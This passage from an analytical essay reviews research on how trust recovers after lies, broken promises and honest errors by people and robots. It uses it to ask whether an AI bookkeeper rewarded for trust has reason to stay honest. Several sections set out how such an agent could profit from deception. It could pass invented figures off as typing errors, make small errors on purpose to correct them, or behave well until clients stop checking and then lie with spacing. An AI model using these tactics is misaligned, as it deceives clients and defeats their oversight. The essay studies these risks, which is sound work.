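| Ignorance, proven | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, unproven | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Dishonesty, proven | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

After a mistake, admitting it was better on both measures, whether or not proof arrived. This favors an honest agent, which has to report its mistakes anyway. After a deliberate wrong, denial was far better as long as nothing was proven. Even when the board exposed the denial as a second lie, her integrity rating was no lower than if she had confessed at the start. Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for false denials and suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty.

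If the reward were perceived integrity, a guilty agent would have no reason to confess, however likely exposure was. If the reward were willingness to hire, denying would score 0.88 points more than confessing if nobody proved the charge and 1.25 points less if somebody did, so confessing would be better on average only if the chance of proof was above 0.88 / (0.88 + 1.25), or about 41 per cent. This threshold is rough because the figures come from two separate experiments.

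The table also suggests a deception that Kim and colleagues didn't test. A guilty candidate who convinced people that the false return was due to ignorance, and apologised for that, would keep an integrity rating of 4.60 or more instead of falling to about 2.7. A trust-rewarded agent that has invented a figure would therefore benefit from calling it a calculation error. These experiments don't show how people would react if they later discovered that the supposed error was deliberate.

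A false accusation does an honest agent little harm if someone later clears it up. Candidates who denied dishonesty and turned out to be innocent received an integrity rating of 5.30, slightly above the 5.11 the pilot group gave before hearing any accusation. Those who apologised for something they hadn't done got only 3.39, even after the board cleared them.

*Denials and apologies* similarly summarizes earlier research, some of it by the same team, as showing that apologies work better after breaches of competence and denials work better after breaches of integrity. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, found the same pattern, and also that trust was harder to repair with groups than with individuals. That could matter to an agent whose clients talk to each other.

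### Selfishness with and without a lie

The interview experiments measured trust within minutes of the accusation. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tracked it for longer, over seven rounds of a trust game. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, each played with a partner who was secretly following a script. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it on, which tripled it to $18.

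Every partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2, and $9 in each round after that. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw the same behaviour. Before round 1, half the participants received a written promise that the partner would return $12, and before round 2 they received another saying that this time the partner really would. The rest received no message before those rounds. Before round 3, some participants in each half also received an apology from their partner, a promise to return $9 from then on, or both.

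The cleanest comparison is between the 31 people who received only the two false promises and the 30 who received no messages at all. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the decisions and estimated how much the false promises changed the probability of passing the money:

| Round | Change in probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.30 |
| 6 | −0.36 |
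| Long run (estimated) | −0.37 |

The first line is surprising because participants knew by round 2 that the first promise had been false, yet the second false promise still persuaded many of them to pass.

In round 3, after two betrayals, both groups trusted their partners about equally little. The lies seem to have limited the recovery, since the same run of fair play won back less trust from the people who had heard the promises. But trust may already have been so low in round 3 that a deeper fall couldn't show up.

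The partners' estimated earnings show how much trust returned. In the long run, people whose partner had been selfish without lying would pass the money about 89 per cent of the time, up from about 46 per cent in the first two rounds, so steady fairness more than repaired the harm. People whose partner had also lied would pass it about 52 per cent of the time in the long run. The 89 and 52 per cent figures estimate the recovery level, R, after the same selfish behaviour without and with deception.

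Lying also made a later promise less effective. A promise before round 3 raised passing by 0.58 when the partner hadn't lied, but by only about 0.07 when the partner had. Neither promise made a difference in the long run, because by then people could judge the partner's actions. The apology had no clear effect, possibly because it offered no explanation or compensation. Other trust-game studies cited in *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* did find that people trusted a partner more after an apology.

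These results look encouraging for an honest agent, but the experiment doesn't compare lies with honest mistakes. A partner who returns nothing has been selfish on purpose, with or without a promise. The bookkeeper's equivalent would be charging a hidden fee, either silently or after promising no fees. An honest mistake is weaker evidence of bad motives than a hidden fee, so trust would probably recover from it at least as well. The lies in this experiment also cost the listener money. A lie that flatters the client might do less damage, as the coin-flip experiments with kind lies suggest.

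The false promises also led people to lose more money. People who received them passed the money about 72 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 46 per cent for the others, so they got nothing back more often. Part of their later caution may come from those losses rather than from doubts about their partner's honesty. Schweitzer and colleagues found some evidence against this, because people who had trusted early, and so been cheated, tended to trust more later on. But those people may have been more trusting throughout, and the experiment didn't vary the losses separately from the promises.

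The long-run figure needs the most caution, because nobody observed a long run. It comes from a curve in which the log-odds of passing in round r equal

A − B·e^(−k(r − 3)),

where A is the level that trust approaches, B is the distance still to go in round 3, and k is the speed of recovery. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated A from only four rounds of fair play, and the curve levels off by assumption. If the deceived group was merely slower, a few more rounds might have closed some of the gap. The standard error of the long-run difference is 0.17, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 0.04 to one of about 0.70. The observed gap of 0.36 in round 6 is much firmer.

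The stakes were also low. The players were strangers who exchanged a few written notes, and each was paid for one randomly chosen round, worth at most $18. Schweitzer and colleagues think that a betrayal in an established relationship would do more harm. They also point out that their design makes trust easier to recover, because participants saw the partner's later fairness even if they had stopped passing money. A client who dismisses the bookkeeper after a lie won't see its next 14 months of honest work.

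### What happens when people can leave

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed sellers on the auction site eBay, where buyers rate each transaction and can take their business elsewhere. A typical seller's sales grew by about 5 per cent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 per cent a week afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived about 25 per cent faster than the first, but each did much less damage.

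This is a large penalty in a setting close to delegated tasks, and it fell on sellers with otherwise good records. However, a negative rating might mean that the seller lied about the goods or that the parcel arrived late, and the sales figures can't separate the two. An honest agent that makes mistakes would face this penalty as well. An agent with one bad mark would also have less reason to protect its record, since a second mark does less damage. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers became more likely to leave the market as their reputation fell, and that they collected more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Some may have been cheating buyers before leaving, while others may have lost interest in the business.

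People who stay after a serious betrayal seem to regain some trust but not all of it. In *How Can I Trust You Again?*, people whose romantic partner had betrayed them recalled high trust before the discovery and a steep drop just after it. By the time of the survey, their trust had risen again by about one point on the rating scale on average, though this varied widely. Those whose partner had shown remorse and accepted responsibility had regained more. The ratings of earlier trust rely on memory, and someone who still feels hurt may remember the past as better than it was.

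The word "repair" can make such results sound better than they are. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, defines trust repair as any rise above the level just after the offence, and "complete repair" as a return to the level before it. An apology can therefore "repair trust" and still leave R far below where it started, so anyone who uses a figure from this literature should check which of the two it measures.

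### Evidence that people forgive

A liar's chance of recovering trust depends partly on how firmly people hold bad impressions. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to hold them less firmly than good ones. Participants watched two people decide whether to take money for giving a stranger painful electric shocks, and one took the money much more readily. According to *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, participants were less certain about the worse person's character and revised their predictions about that person faster. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* later also found greater uncertainty about the worse person, although the difference was much weaker among participants with the disorder.

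Siegel and colleagues think this flexibility lets people stay on guard and still resume cooperation if a bad first impression was wrong. A liar that reforms would then recover more quickly than the 14 months in the example above. Honest agents also benefit, because people revise good impressions more slowly, so a long clean record may soften the effect of a mistake. But the participants were strangers to the people they judged, had lost nothing themselves, and were judging greed and cruelty rather than lying. Someone who catches a liar has an extra reason for doubt, because the liar may be faking the later good behaviour too.

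Politics provides clearer cases of people who recognise a falsehood and forgive it. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. Kim and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a candidate accused of sexual or financial misconduct won more votes, and seemed more honest, after denying it than after apologising.

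The number of falsehoods seems to matter only a little. In 2020, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues gave American participants a mix of true and false statements by politicians and then told them which were which. When there were as many true statements as false ones, participants stopped believing the false ones but felt the same about the politician. When false statements heavily outnumbered true ones, participants liked the politician only very slightly less. These results support the earlier worry that an agent rewarded for being liked could lose almost nothing when its lies are exposed, even among users who no longer believe them.

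## Check whether people forgive machines in the same way

The politicians, accountants and sellers in these studies were all human, and people may treat machines differently. César Hidalgo and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts when done by a human and when done by a machine, and concluded that people mostly judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If trust works the same way, a client who finds a wrong figure may not care whether the AI bookkeeper invented it or miscalculated, and the bookkeeper would have much less reason to be honest.

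### One explosion with two explanations

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 44 students, who played two scouting missions in a military computer game. Each student followed a partner who could detect explosives. For half of them the partner was a robot, and for the rest it was a soldier controlled by a person they had met. In each mission the partner led the student into an explosion, which hurt nobody, and explained it shortly afterwards. In one mission the partner said its sensor had been too weak and it had failed to advise the student correctly. In the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

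The students rated the partner on a five-point scale. These are the averages for both kinds of partner together:

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
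| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the sensor at least partly repaired all three ratings. Admitting the choice repaired only the ability rating, and students then saw the partner as less benevolent than before it had said anything. The pattern was the same for robot and human partners, so these students cared about a robot's intentions.

With only 22 students per partner type, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between humans and robots. Both partners were also characters on a screen. The partner who blamed the sensor also admitted a failure, which sounds like an apology, so the two explanations differed in more than intention.

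Nobody lied in this experiment, but students rated the partner 1.1 points lower on benevolence when it admitted choosing the fast route than when it reported a sensor fault. However, their willingness to take the partner on another mission didn't differ reliably between the two explanations, so a reward based on repeat use might hardly reflect the difference in benevolence ratings.

Candour about an unpopular choice did better in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight people fought fires in a computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was getting someone else out of the building, and it arrived 30 seconds later. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy". The other half read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The players rated their trust out of ten at several points:

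| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason made little difference at first, but by the end it had restored trust almost completely. Kox and colleagues took their last rating soon after the explanation, so they might have missed such a slow recovery. The reasons also differed, and saving a stranger is easier to forgive than saving time. The players couldn't see the evacuation, so until somebody checked, an invented one would presumably have restored trust just as well.

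### The same mistake by a person and a robot

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) found that people punished a robot's mistake less harshly than a person's. Some researchers expect the opposite, on the grounds that people expect machines to be perfect. In the study, forty people built figures from blocks while a teammate gave spoken instructions. The teammate was a person for half of them and a humanoid robot for the rest. In the second of three rounds, the teammate left out a block and then took the blame. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, and that round went perfectly.

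| Rating | Teammate | Round 1 | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to rely | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

The mistake lowered people's willingness to rely on the human by 1.75 points and on the robot by 0.37. Trust in the robot probably had less room to fall, because people were wary of it from the start. People even saw the robot as kinder after it made a mistake and admitted it. That is encouraging for an honest agent, although people may have warmed to the robot as they got used to it. Guo had no group whose robot made no mistakes, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

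Better opinions of the robot didn't bring much more reliance on it. Between the first and last rounds, its benevolence rating rose by 1.63 points, but willingness to rely on it rose by only 0.21 and stayed well below the figure for the human. Guo counts this as a weaker recovery for the robot. I would say instead that willingness to rely on the robot returned to its starting point, which was low. An apology might therefore raise a trust-rewarded agent's survey score a good deal without persuading anyone to give it more work. Even "willingness to rely" was a questionnaire answer, and people may act differently when they have something to lose.

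### A robot that breaks its promise

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a small robot called Echo. Before the third of ten one-minute rounds, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship, but then broke the promise. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it cheered. After the round it either apologised or denied having pushed the button.

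In the next round the players got a power-up of their own. They could freeze Echo or blast asteroids, which earned more points on average (90 against 58). The shares who froze Echo were:

| How Echo presented the act | Apologised | Denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| On purpose | 30% | 60% |

An apparent intention and a denial each roughly doubled retaliation. The effect of intention was brief, however. When the players had two more chances to freeze Echo, those who had seen it cheer were no more likely to freeze it than the others.

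The survey at the end of the game gave a different result for denial. On a seven-point trust scale, Echo scored 3.54 when it apologised for a wrong button and 2.73 when it denied pushing one. After a deliberate act, denial scored slightly higher than apology, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Players who had seen Echo cheer and then deny everything were also less sure that it had lied to them (5.05 out of 7) than those who had heard it apologise (6.50). An apology for a deliberate act confirms that Echo broke the promise, whereas even a ridiculous denial leaves a little room for doubt.

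This can be reconciled with the tax accountant experiments, because denial helped the accountant only while the charge of dishonesty was unproven. Echo's players had just watched it cheer, which is close to a guilty verdict, and they reacted much as people did to the accountant after the board ruled against her. Denial hardly changed their trust ratings but made them treat Echo worse.

Other work on robots has had mixed results. Kox and colleagues note that some studies found denials work better after breaches of integrity and apologies after breaches of ability, while another found the opposite. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Breaches of integrity lowered moral trust more, and breaches of competence affected performance trust, as they do between people. But denial made participants the most uncomfortable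 after both kinds of breach. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists several possible reasons for the mixed results, including the timing of the repair, how serious the violation was and how human the robot seemed. A designer can't safely assume that denial will restore trust in a machine, especially where users can see what it did.

Players also tended to agree that Echo had lied (5.05 out of 7) when it apologized and said it had pressed the wrong button. A broken promise apparently looks like a lie even when the machine says it made a mistake, so an honest agent that promises more than it can deliver may be taken for a liar. Sebo and colleagues measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Echo kept its word, so we can't tell from their figures how much the broken promise reduced trust.

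Some players forgave Echo completely. Of the 20 who said they had promised not to freeze it in return, 18 never froze it, compared with about half of the others. They also trusted it more afterwards, but they may just have been trusting people to begin with.

### A robot that lies about the police

Few experiments have had a machine tell people an outright lie that they then discovered. Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard ran one in 2023, described in *Lying About Lying*, with 341 people online and 20 in person. Participants drove a friend to hospital in a simulation, and a robotic assistant told them its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival they learned there had been no police, and they asked the assistant why it had given them false information.

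The assistant gave one of five replies. In one, it neither apologised nor admitted anything. In another, it said only "I am sorry". In the other three, it apologised for deceiving the driver, either briefly, with a lot of emotion, or with the explanation that the driver had seemed upset and might have driven recklessly.

None of the replies restored trust completely. The bare "I am sorry" kept the most trust, and among the replies that admitted the lie, the one that gave the reason for it did best. Webber thinks this is because people don't yet see robots as capable of deception, so they take a robot's false information for a malfunction unless told otherwise.

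Every participant knew that the warning was false, and the drive to the hospital was the same for all of them. The admission also revealed that the falsehood was deliberate, and people who knew this trusted the machine less. This is evidence that people don't judge machines only by results, and it supports the premise that a recognised lie reduces trust more than an apparent fault does. That difference also gives a liar a motive to let its lies pass as faults. The lie was meant to protect the driver, so a selfish lie might have reduced trust more.

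People seem to judge a machine's lies differently depending on their purpose. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a survey in which nearly 500 people judged robots' lies in written scenarios. They disapproved most of hidden deception, such as a cleaning robot that secretly films, and were more lenient about a lie that spares a patient pain. This resembles the results for kind lies between people. But respondents were reporting what they approved of, not reacting to a robot they had just caught lying to them.

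### Errors that the machine corrects itself

An honest agent often has to point out its own mistakes, and here the results are better for it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk Drew made a common false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the correction came from Drew itself, from a second chatbot presented as an expert, or from a web page. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally, but they had different effects on Drew's reputation, measured on seven-point scales:

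| Who corrected Drew | Trustworthiness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

People who heard the correction from Drew often took it as a sign of honesty. When it came from another source, some thought worse of Drew's motives. One decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". So a plain error can look like an integrity violation if someone else exposes it. Similarly, the disclosure of AI use did more harm when it came from a third party.

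Sen and Lee found that a chatbot fares better when it corrects its own error than when someone else does, so a chatbot that stays silent again risks the worse outcome if someone else notices. They also conclude that self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged, but their data can't establish this because they didn't measure trust before the error or include a comparison group that saw no error.

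Sen and Lee cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. If that effect is reliable, an agent rewarded for trust could deliberately make small errors in order to correct them. The corrections would be accurate, but the agent would still be deceiving people.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) looked at how much a robot has to admit. Fifty-four people solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in three of them, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grasp one. After a failure, the robot sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened, and sometimes apologised and said that something might have gone wrong. In the remaining cases, it named the fault, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece.

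People trusted the robot more if it acknowledged misplacing or dropping a piece. When it froze, acknowledging the failure made no reliable difference. Surprisingly, a vague admission earned about as much trust as an exact diagnosis with a repair. The groups were small, so the study may have missed a modest advantage for the diagnosis and repair. Still, an agent trained on ratings like these might learn to say "something may be wrong with my figures" and leave the client to find the error.

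### When the failures keep coming

In the same experiment, trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and stayed near that level through the next two. Tabatabaei and colleagues expected a repeated fault to do less damage than a series of different ones, because people can learn to work around it. They found this effect on perceived intelligence after the second failure, but not reliably on trust. They had told participants to expect minor errors, and asked only about reliability and skill, not honesty.

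People's willingness to keep working with a robot may fall faster than their ratings of it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot that delivered items or gathered information and apologised when it failed. After one failure, 90 per cent were willing to try again, but after two, only 63 per cent were. The apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable.

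In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that kept making mistakes. None of the robot's apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored its trustworthiness after three mistakes. Webb and colleagues point out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover from the last one. In the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, Esterwood says that a robot able to learn from its mistakes may never get the chance to show that it can.

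Tabatabaei and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But in *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had offered a general apology. An agent with a low discount factor would therefore promise freely, while an honest agent can promise only what it expects to deliver. The honest agent gains less trust now but loses less if it fails again.

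Imperfect machines can earn trust over time. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and others in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. They also cite a study in which logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions. Honest errors may therefore do little lasting harm to trust if they are predictable and don't drive people away early.

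### How far the human results carry over

The experiments cover four kinds of violation, and only one of them is a lie in the strict sense. None followed people for long afterwards:

| Violation | Study | What followed the violation |
|---|---|---|
| True lie | Rogers, Webber and Howard | One reply from the assistant |
| Broken promise | Sebo and colleagues | Seven one-minute rounds |
| Disliked choice | Kox and colleagues | The rest of a 12-minute mission |
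| Disliked choice | Webb and colleagues | About ten minutes of play |
| Plain error | Guo | One more building task |
| Plain error | Sen and Lee | The rest of a 15-minute chat |
| Plain error | Tabatabaei and colleagues | The rest of a half-hour session |

The direction of the human results seems to hold for machines. People thought worse of a machine when the harm looked deliberate, whether it had chosen a dangerous route, broken a promise or lied about the police. I am fairly confident that a lie clients recognise reduces their trust in an AI bookkeeper more than a miscalculation of the same size does, at least at first and on measures that include integrity or benevolence.

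These experiments don't establish how large the difference is, because none of them gives a recovery level, R, for a machine caught lying. The nearest figures are the 89 and 52 per cent from the human trust game with false promises. Anyone who uses them for an AI agent should try a wide range around them, including the case where the two figures are equal. Sebo and colleagues' result is a reason to take that case seriously, since the extra retaliation for a deliberate act disappeared within a few minutes.

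Dishonesty may also reduce trust in a machine less than trust in a person, for two reasons. Guo's first-round ratings suggest that people expect little benevolence from a machine, so they have less trust in its benevolence to lose. And people who assume that machines malfunction rather than lie will penalise them for dishonesty less often, though that assumption may weaken as the public hears more about AI systems that deceive.

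A designer who needs a better estimate could run a fairly simple experiment. The designer would give several hundred clients the same wrong figure, with the same loss, and tell half of them that the agent made it up and the other half that it miscalculated, then measure how much work each group delegates over the following months. Clients who stopped using the agent would still need to see its later record. Otherwise, the designer couldn't tell those who never forgave the agent from those who never saw it improve.

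## Estimate how often a lie is found out and seen as a lie

In the experiment just described, the designer tells clients whether the agent lied or miscalculated. Ordinary clients have to spot the wrong figure themselves and then guess how it came about. The exposure probability, q, is therefore the product of two chances. Call f the chance that someone finds a false statement to be false, and a the chance that they then take it for a lie and not a mistake. The trust an agent can expect to lose by telling a lie is

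f × [a × loss from a lie + (1 − a) × loss from an error].

### Lies that pass as mistakes

Suppose a client's trust runs from 0 to 100, a recognised lie costs 60 points and an apparent mistake costs 20. Suppose also that the client discovers 30 per cent of the bookkeeper's false figures. The expected loss from one lie then depends on a:

| Chance that the client takes a discovered lie for a lie (a) | Expected loss in points |
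|---|---|
| 100% | 18 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 10% | 7.2 |
| 0% | 6 |

If the lie brings in 8 points of trust, it is worth telling only when a is below about 17 per cent. The bookkeeper can bring a below that level without hiding its lies any better, by inventing figures that look like typing errors, such as two swapped digits, and apologising for the mistake when the client complains.

Disguising a lie as a careless mistake helps the agent only because it loses 40 points more when clients see a lie than when they see a mistake.

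Clients also sometimes take an honest agent's mistakes for lies. Call the chance of this b. A discovered lie then loses the agent only (a − b) × 40 points more than a discovered mistake. If clients guess "lie" half the time in both cases, a lie and a mistake each lose the agent 40 points, and the honest agent gains nothing from the gap. In most of the experiments that measured the two losses, participants either learned the cause or could easily guess it, which puts a near 1 and b near 0. Ordinary clients will usually distinguish less sharply between lies and mistakes.

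There is little evidence on how often people see a machine's lie as a lie (a) or mistake its honest error for one (b). Players tended to think the robot Echo had lied even when it said it had hit the wrong button, which suggests a high b. Drivers who got a false police warning may have taken it for a malfunction, which suggests a low a. A high b and a low a would each weaken the case for honesty.

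A bookkeeper that keeps using pretended carelessness as an excuse might, however, start to look dishonest. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined results from 153 samples and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). An honest bookkeeper that really is careless might look dishonest for the same reason.

### How often people notice a false statement

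People are poor at spotting lies by judgement alone. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths on the spot, without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and mistook 39 per cent of the truths for lies. At those rates, if one statement in 20 were a lie, only about 6 per cent of the statements they called lies would be lies.

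Even the 47 per cent is probably too high for everyday life. Experiments of this kind usually make half the statements lies and ask participants to look for them. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of using that proportion. Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard whoever they are dealing with as honest. A client reading a typed report also has no tone of voice to judge.

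Whether a lie is discovered therefore depends mostly on whether people check, and surveys differ widely on how often they do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7 per cent of respondents said they verified a chatbot's answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and another in which fewer than one user in three checked. These figures can all be right, because people who sometimes check answers may still often rely on them unchecked.

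People also check some kinds of chatbot output more than others. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, which kinds they always verify. Of these users, 68 per cent named facts, 52 per cent numbers and only 37 per cent creative ideas. An invented tax threshold is therefore more likely to be found out than false praise for a dull logo.

One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reads through the results and looks further only "if something seems off". This habit should catch mistakes more often than lies, because a liar can avoid numbers that look wrong. If so, a designer who estimates f from ordinary errors will set it too high for lies.

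In experiments, people given deliberately wrong answers noticed few of the errors at the time. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give the wrong answer about half the time. People who consulted it rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers. They also rejected 7 per cent of its right ones, so a rejection doesn't always mean that someone spotted an error. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20 to 42 per cent.

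People could at least find the error in the puzzles by thinking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered them AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In one of its five experiments, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without the AI and 3 per cent with it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and fining them 10 cents for each wrong one made them somewhat more careful, but still only 17 per cent of their answers were right when they had the AI.

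Expertise helps people detect false claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found errors in 9 of the 12 answers that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, and in two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. But a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up.

People may also check less when the work looks finished. In Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of 9,830 conversations with its Claude models, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced something like a document or an app. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they would have missed any testing users did elsewhere.

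All this suggests that an ordinary user notices perhaps one wrong answer in five on reading it, and far fewer when the subject is unfamiliar. However, the experiments ended before any consequences could appear. A client who believes an invented bank balance will find out when a payment bounces. The two routes combine as

f = 1 − (1 − chance that the client catches it) × (1 − chance that events reveal it).

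A designer can estimate the chance that a lie is found out by planting a few known mistakes, counting how many clients report them, and then correcting the mistakes that go unreported. The count will be somewhat low, because some clients will notice a mistake and not report it.

### A good record makes later lies safer

People usually stop checking the work of someone they trust, so f, which has been fixed until now, tends to fall as trust grows. Suppose a new client catches half of the bookkeeper's false figures, a trusting client catches a tenth, and events reveal 5 per cent of those each client misses. Then f is 52.5 per cent with the new client and 14.5 per cent with the trusting one. If clients take half of the discovered lies for lies, one lie loses the bookkeeper an expected 21 points early on and 5.8 points later. A lie that gains it 8 points would therefore leave it worse off in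 the first month but better off after two clean years. The trusted bookkeeper has more trust to lose, but it would need about 3.6 times as much at stake for the expected loss to be as large as it was early on.

This is a problem for the five-step argument, in which a long honest record makes honesty more valuable, because the record also makes dishonesty less risky. The problem is worst for an agent that is rewarded when people rely on it without checking, since whatever raises its reward also lowers f, the share of lies that are found out and seen as lies.

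Some theorists define trust as reduced checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) introduced strategies that check a partner closely at first and only occasionally once the partner has proved reliable. The paper predicts that people will use these strategies even more with machines than with each other, because a machine's actions are harder to verify.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI users and developers who interact over ten rounds. Developers supply either a safe system, which costs them extra, or an unsafe one, for which they may pay a penalty. Users have five strategies. They can adopt the system without checking it, refuse it, or check it every round. They can also check it until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. The fifth strategy is to check less after seeing three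 unsafe rounds. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

When the penalty was smaller than the cost of safety, the result depended on how expensive checking was:

- With cheap checks, developers soon all supplied safe systems.
- When a check cost an eighth of what a safe system was worth to the user, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking once systems were safe, developers took advantage, and users became watchful again.
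- When a check cost a quarter of that value, users gave up checking, developers turned unsafe and users then abandoned the technology.

In another version, where users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, a fairly small group of occasional checkers kept developers acting safely even when checks were more expensive. This helps the case for honesty, because it means most users can be trusting as long as a few sometimes check.

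But in this model a developer is either safe or unsafe from the first round to the last, so even a few early checks expose the bad ones. A trust-rewarded agent could behave well until the checks stop. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, included a strategy that does exactly this in an earlier model of two players who meet repeatedly. If the trusting player checks with probability p in each round, the traitor can expect to get in

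[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p

betrayals over the n rounds that remain, counting the one that exposes it. With a check every fourth round on average, that is about 4 betrayals. With a check every 25th round and 47 rounds to go, it is about 21, and the traitor has a 15 per cent chance of never being caught. Trusting strategies stayed common in the simulations all the same. Perret and colleagues note that unchecked rounds hide honest errors too, so the reliable partner gains something from being trusted. They also assume that a player who discovers a betrayal never trusts again, which is harsher than most of the evidence on forgiveness.

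Some AI systems already check each other less when a teammate has proved reliable. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had language models play an escape game in teams of four, where checking a teammate's answer cost a coin and relying on a wrong one could be fatal. When one teammate, which followed a script, was always right, four of the six models tested made roughly 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks than copies that remembered nothing from earlier games. A Claude Opus model, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Two smaller models cut back much less. These figures include checks on the whole team, not just the scripted teammate, and come from only five runs per model.

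The trusting AIs resumed their checks after failures, and they stayed suspicious much longer after two failures in a row than after two far apart. A liar in such a team would benefit from spacing out its lies. People may respond differently from these AIs.

The evidence on whether people check less when they trust more is mixed. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with a repeated trust game in which players checked their partner less when they had to pay for it, and less again in later rounds. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But Pyae found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much frequent users trusted chatbots and how often they said they double-checked them. Pyae concludes that checking has become a routine compatible with trust.

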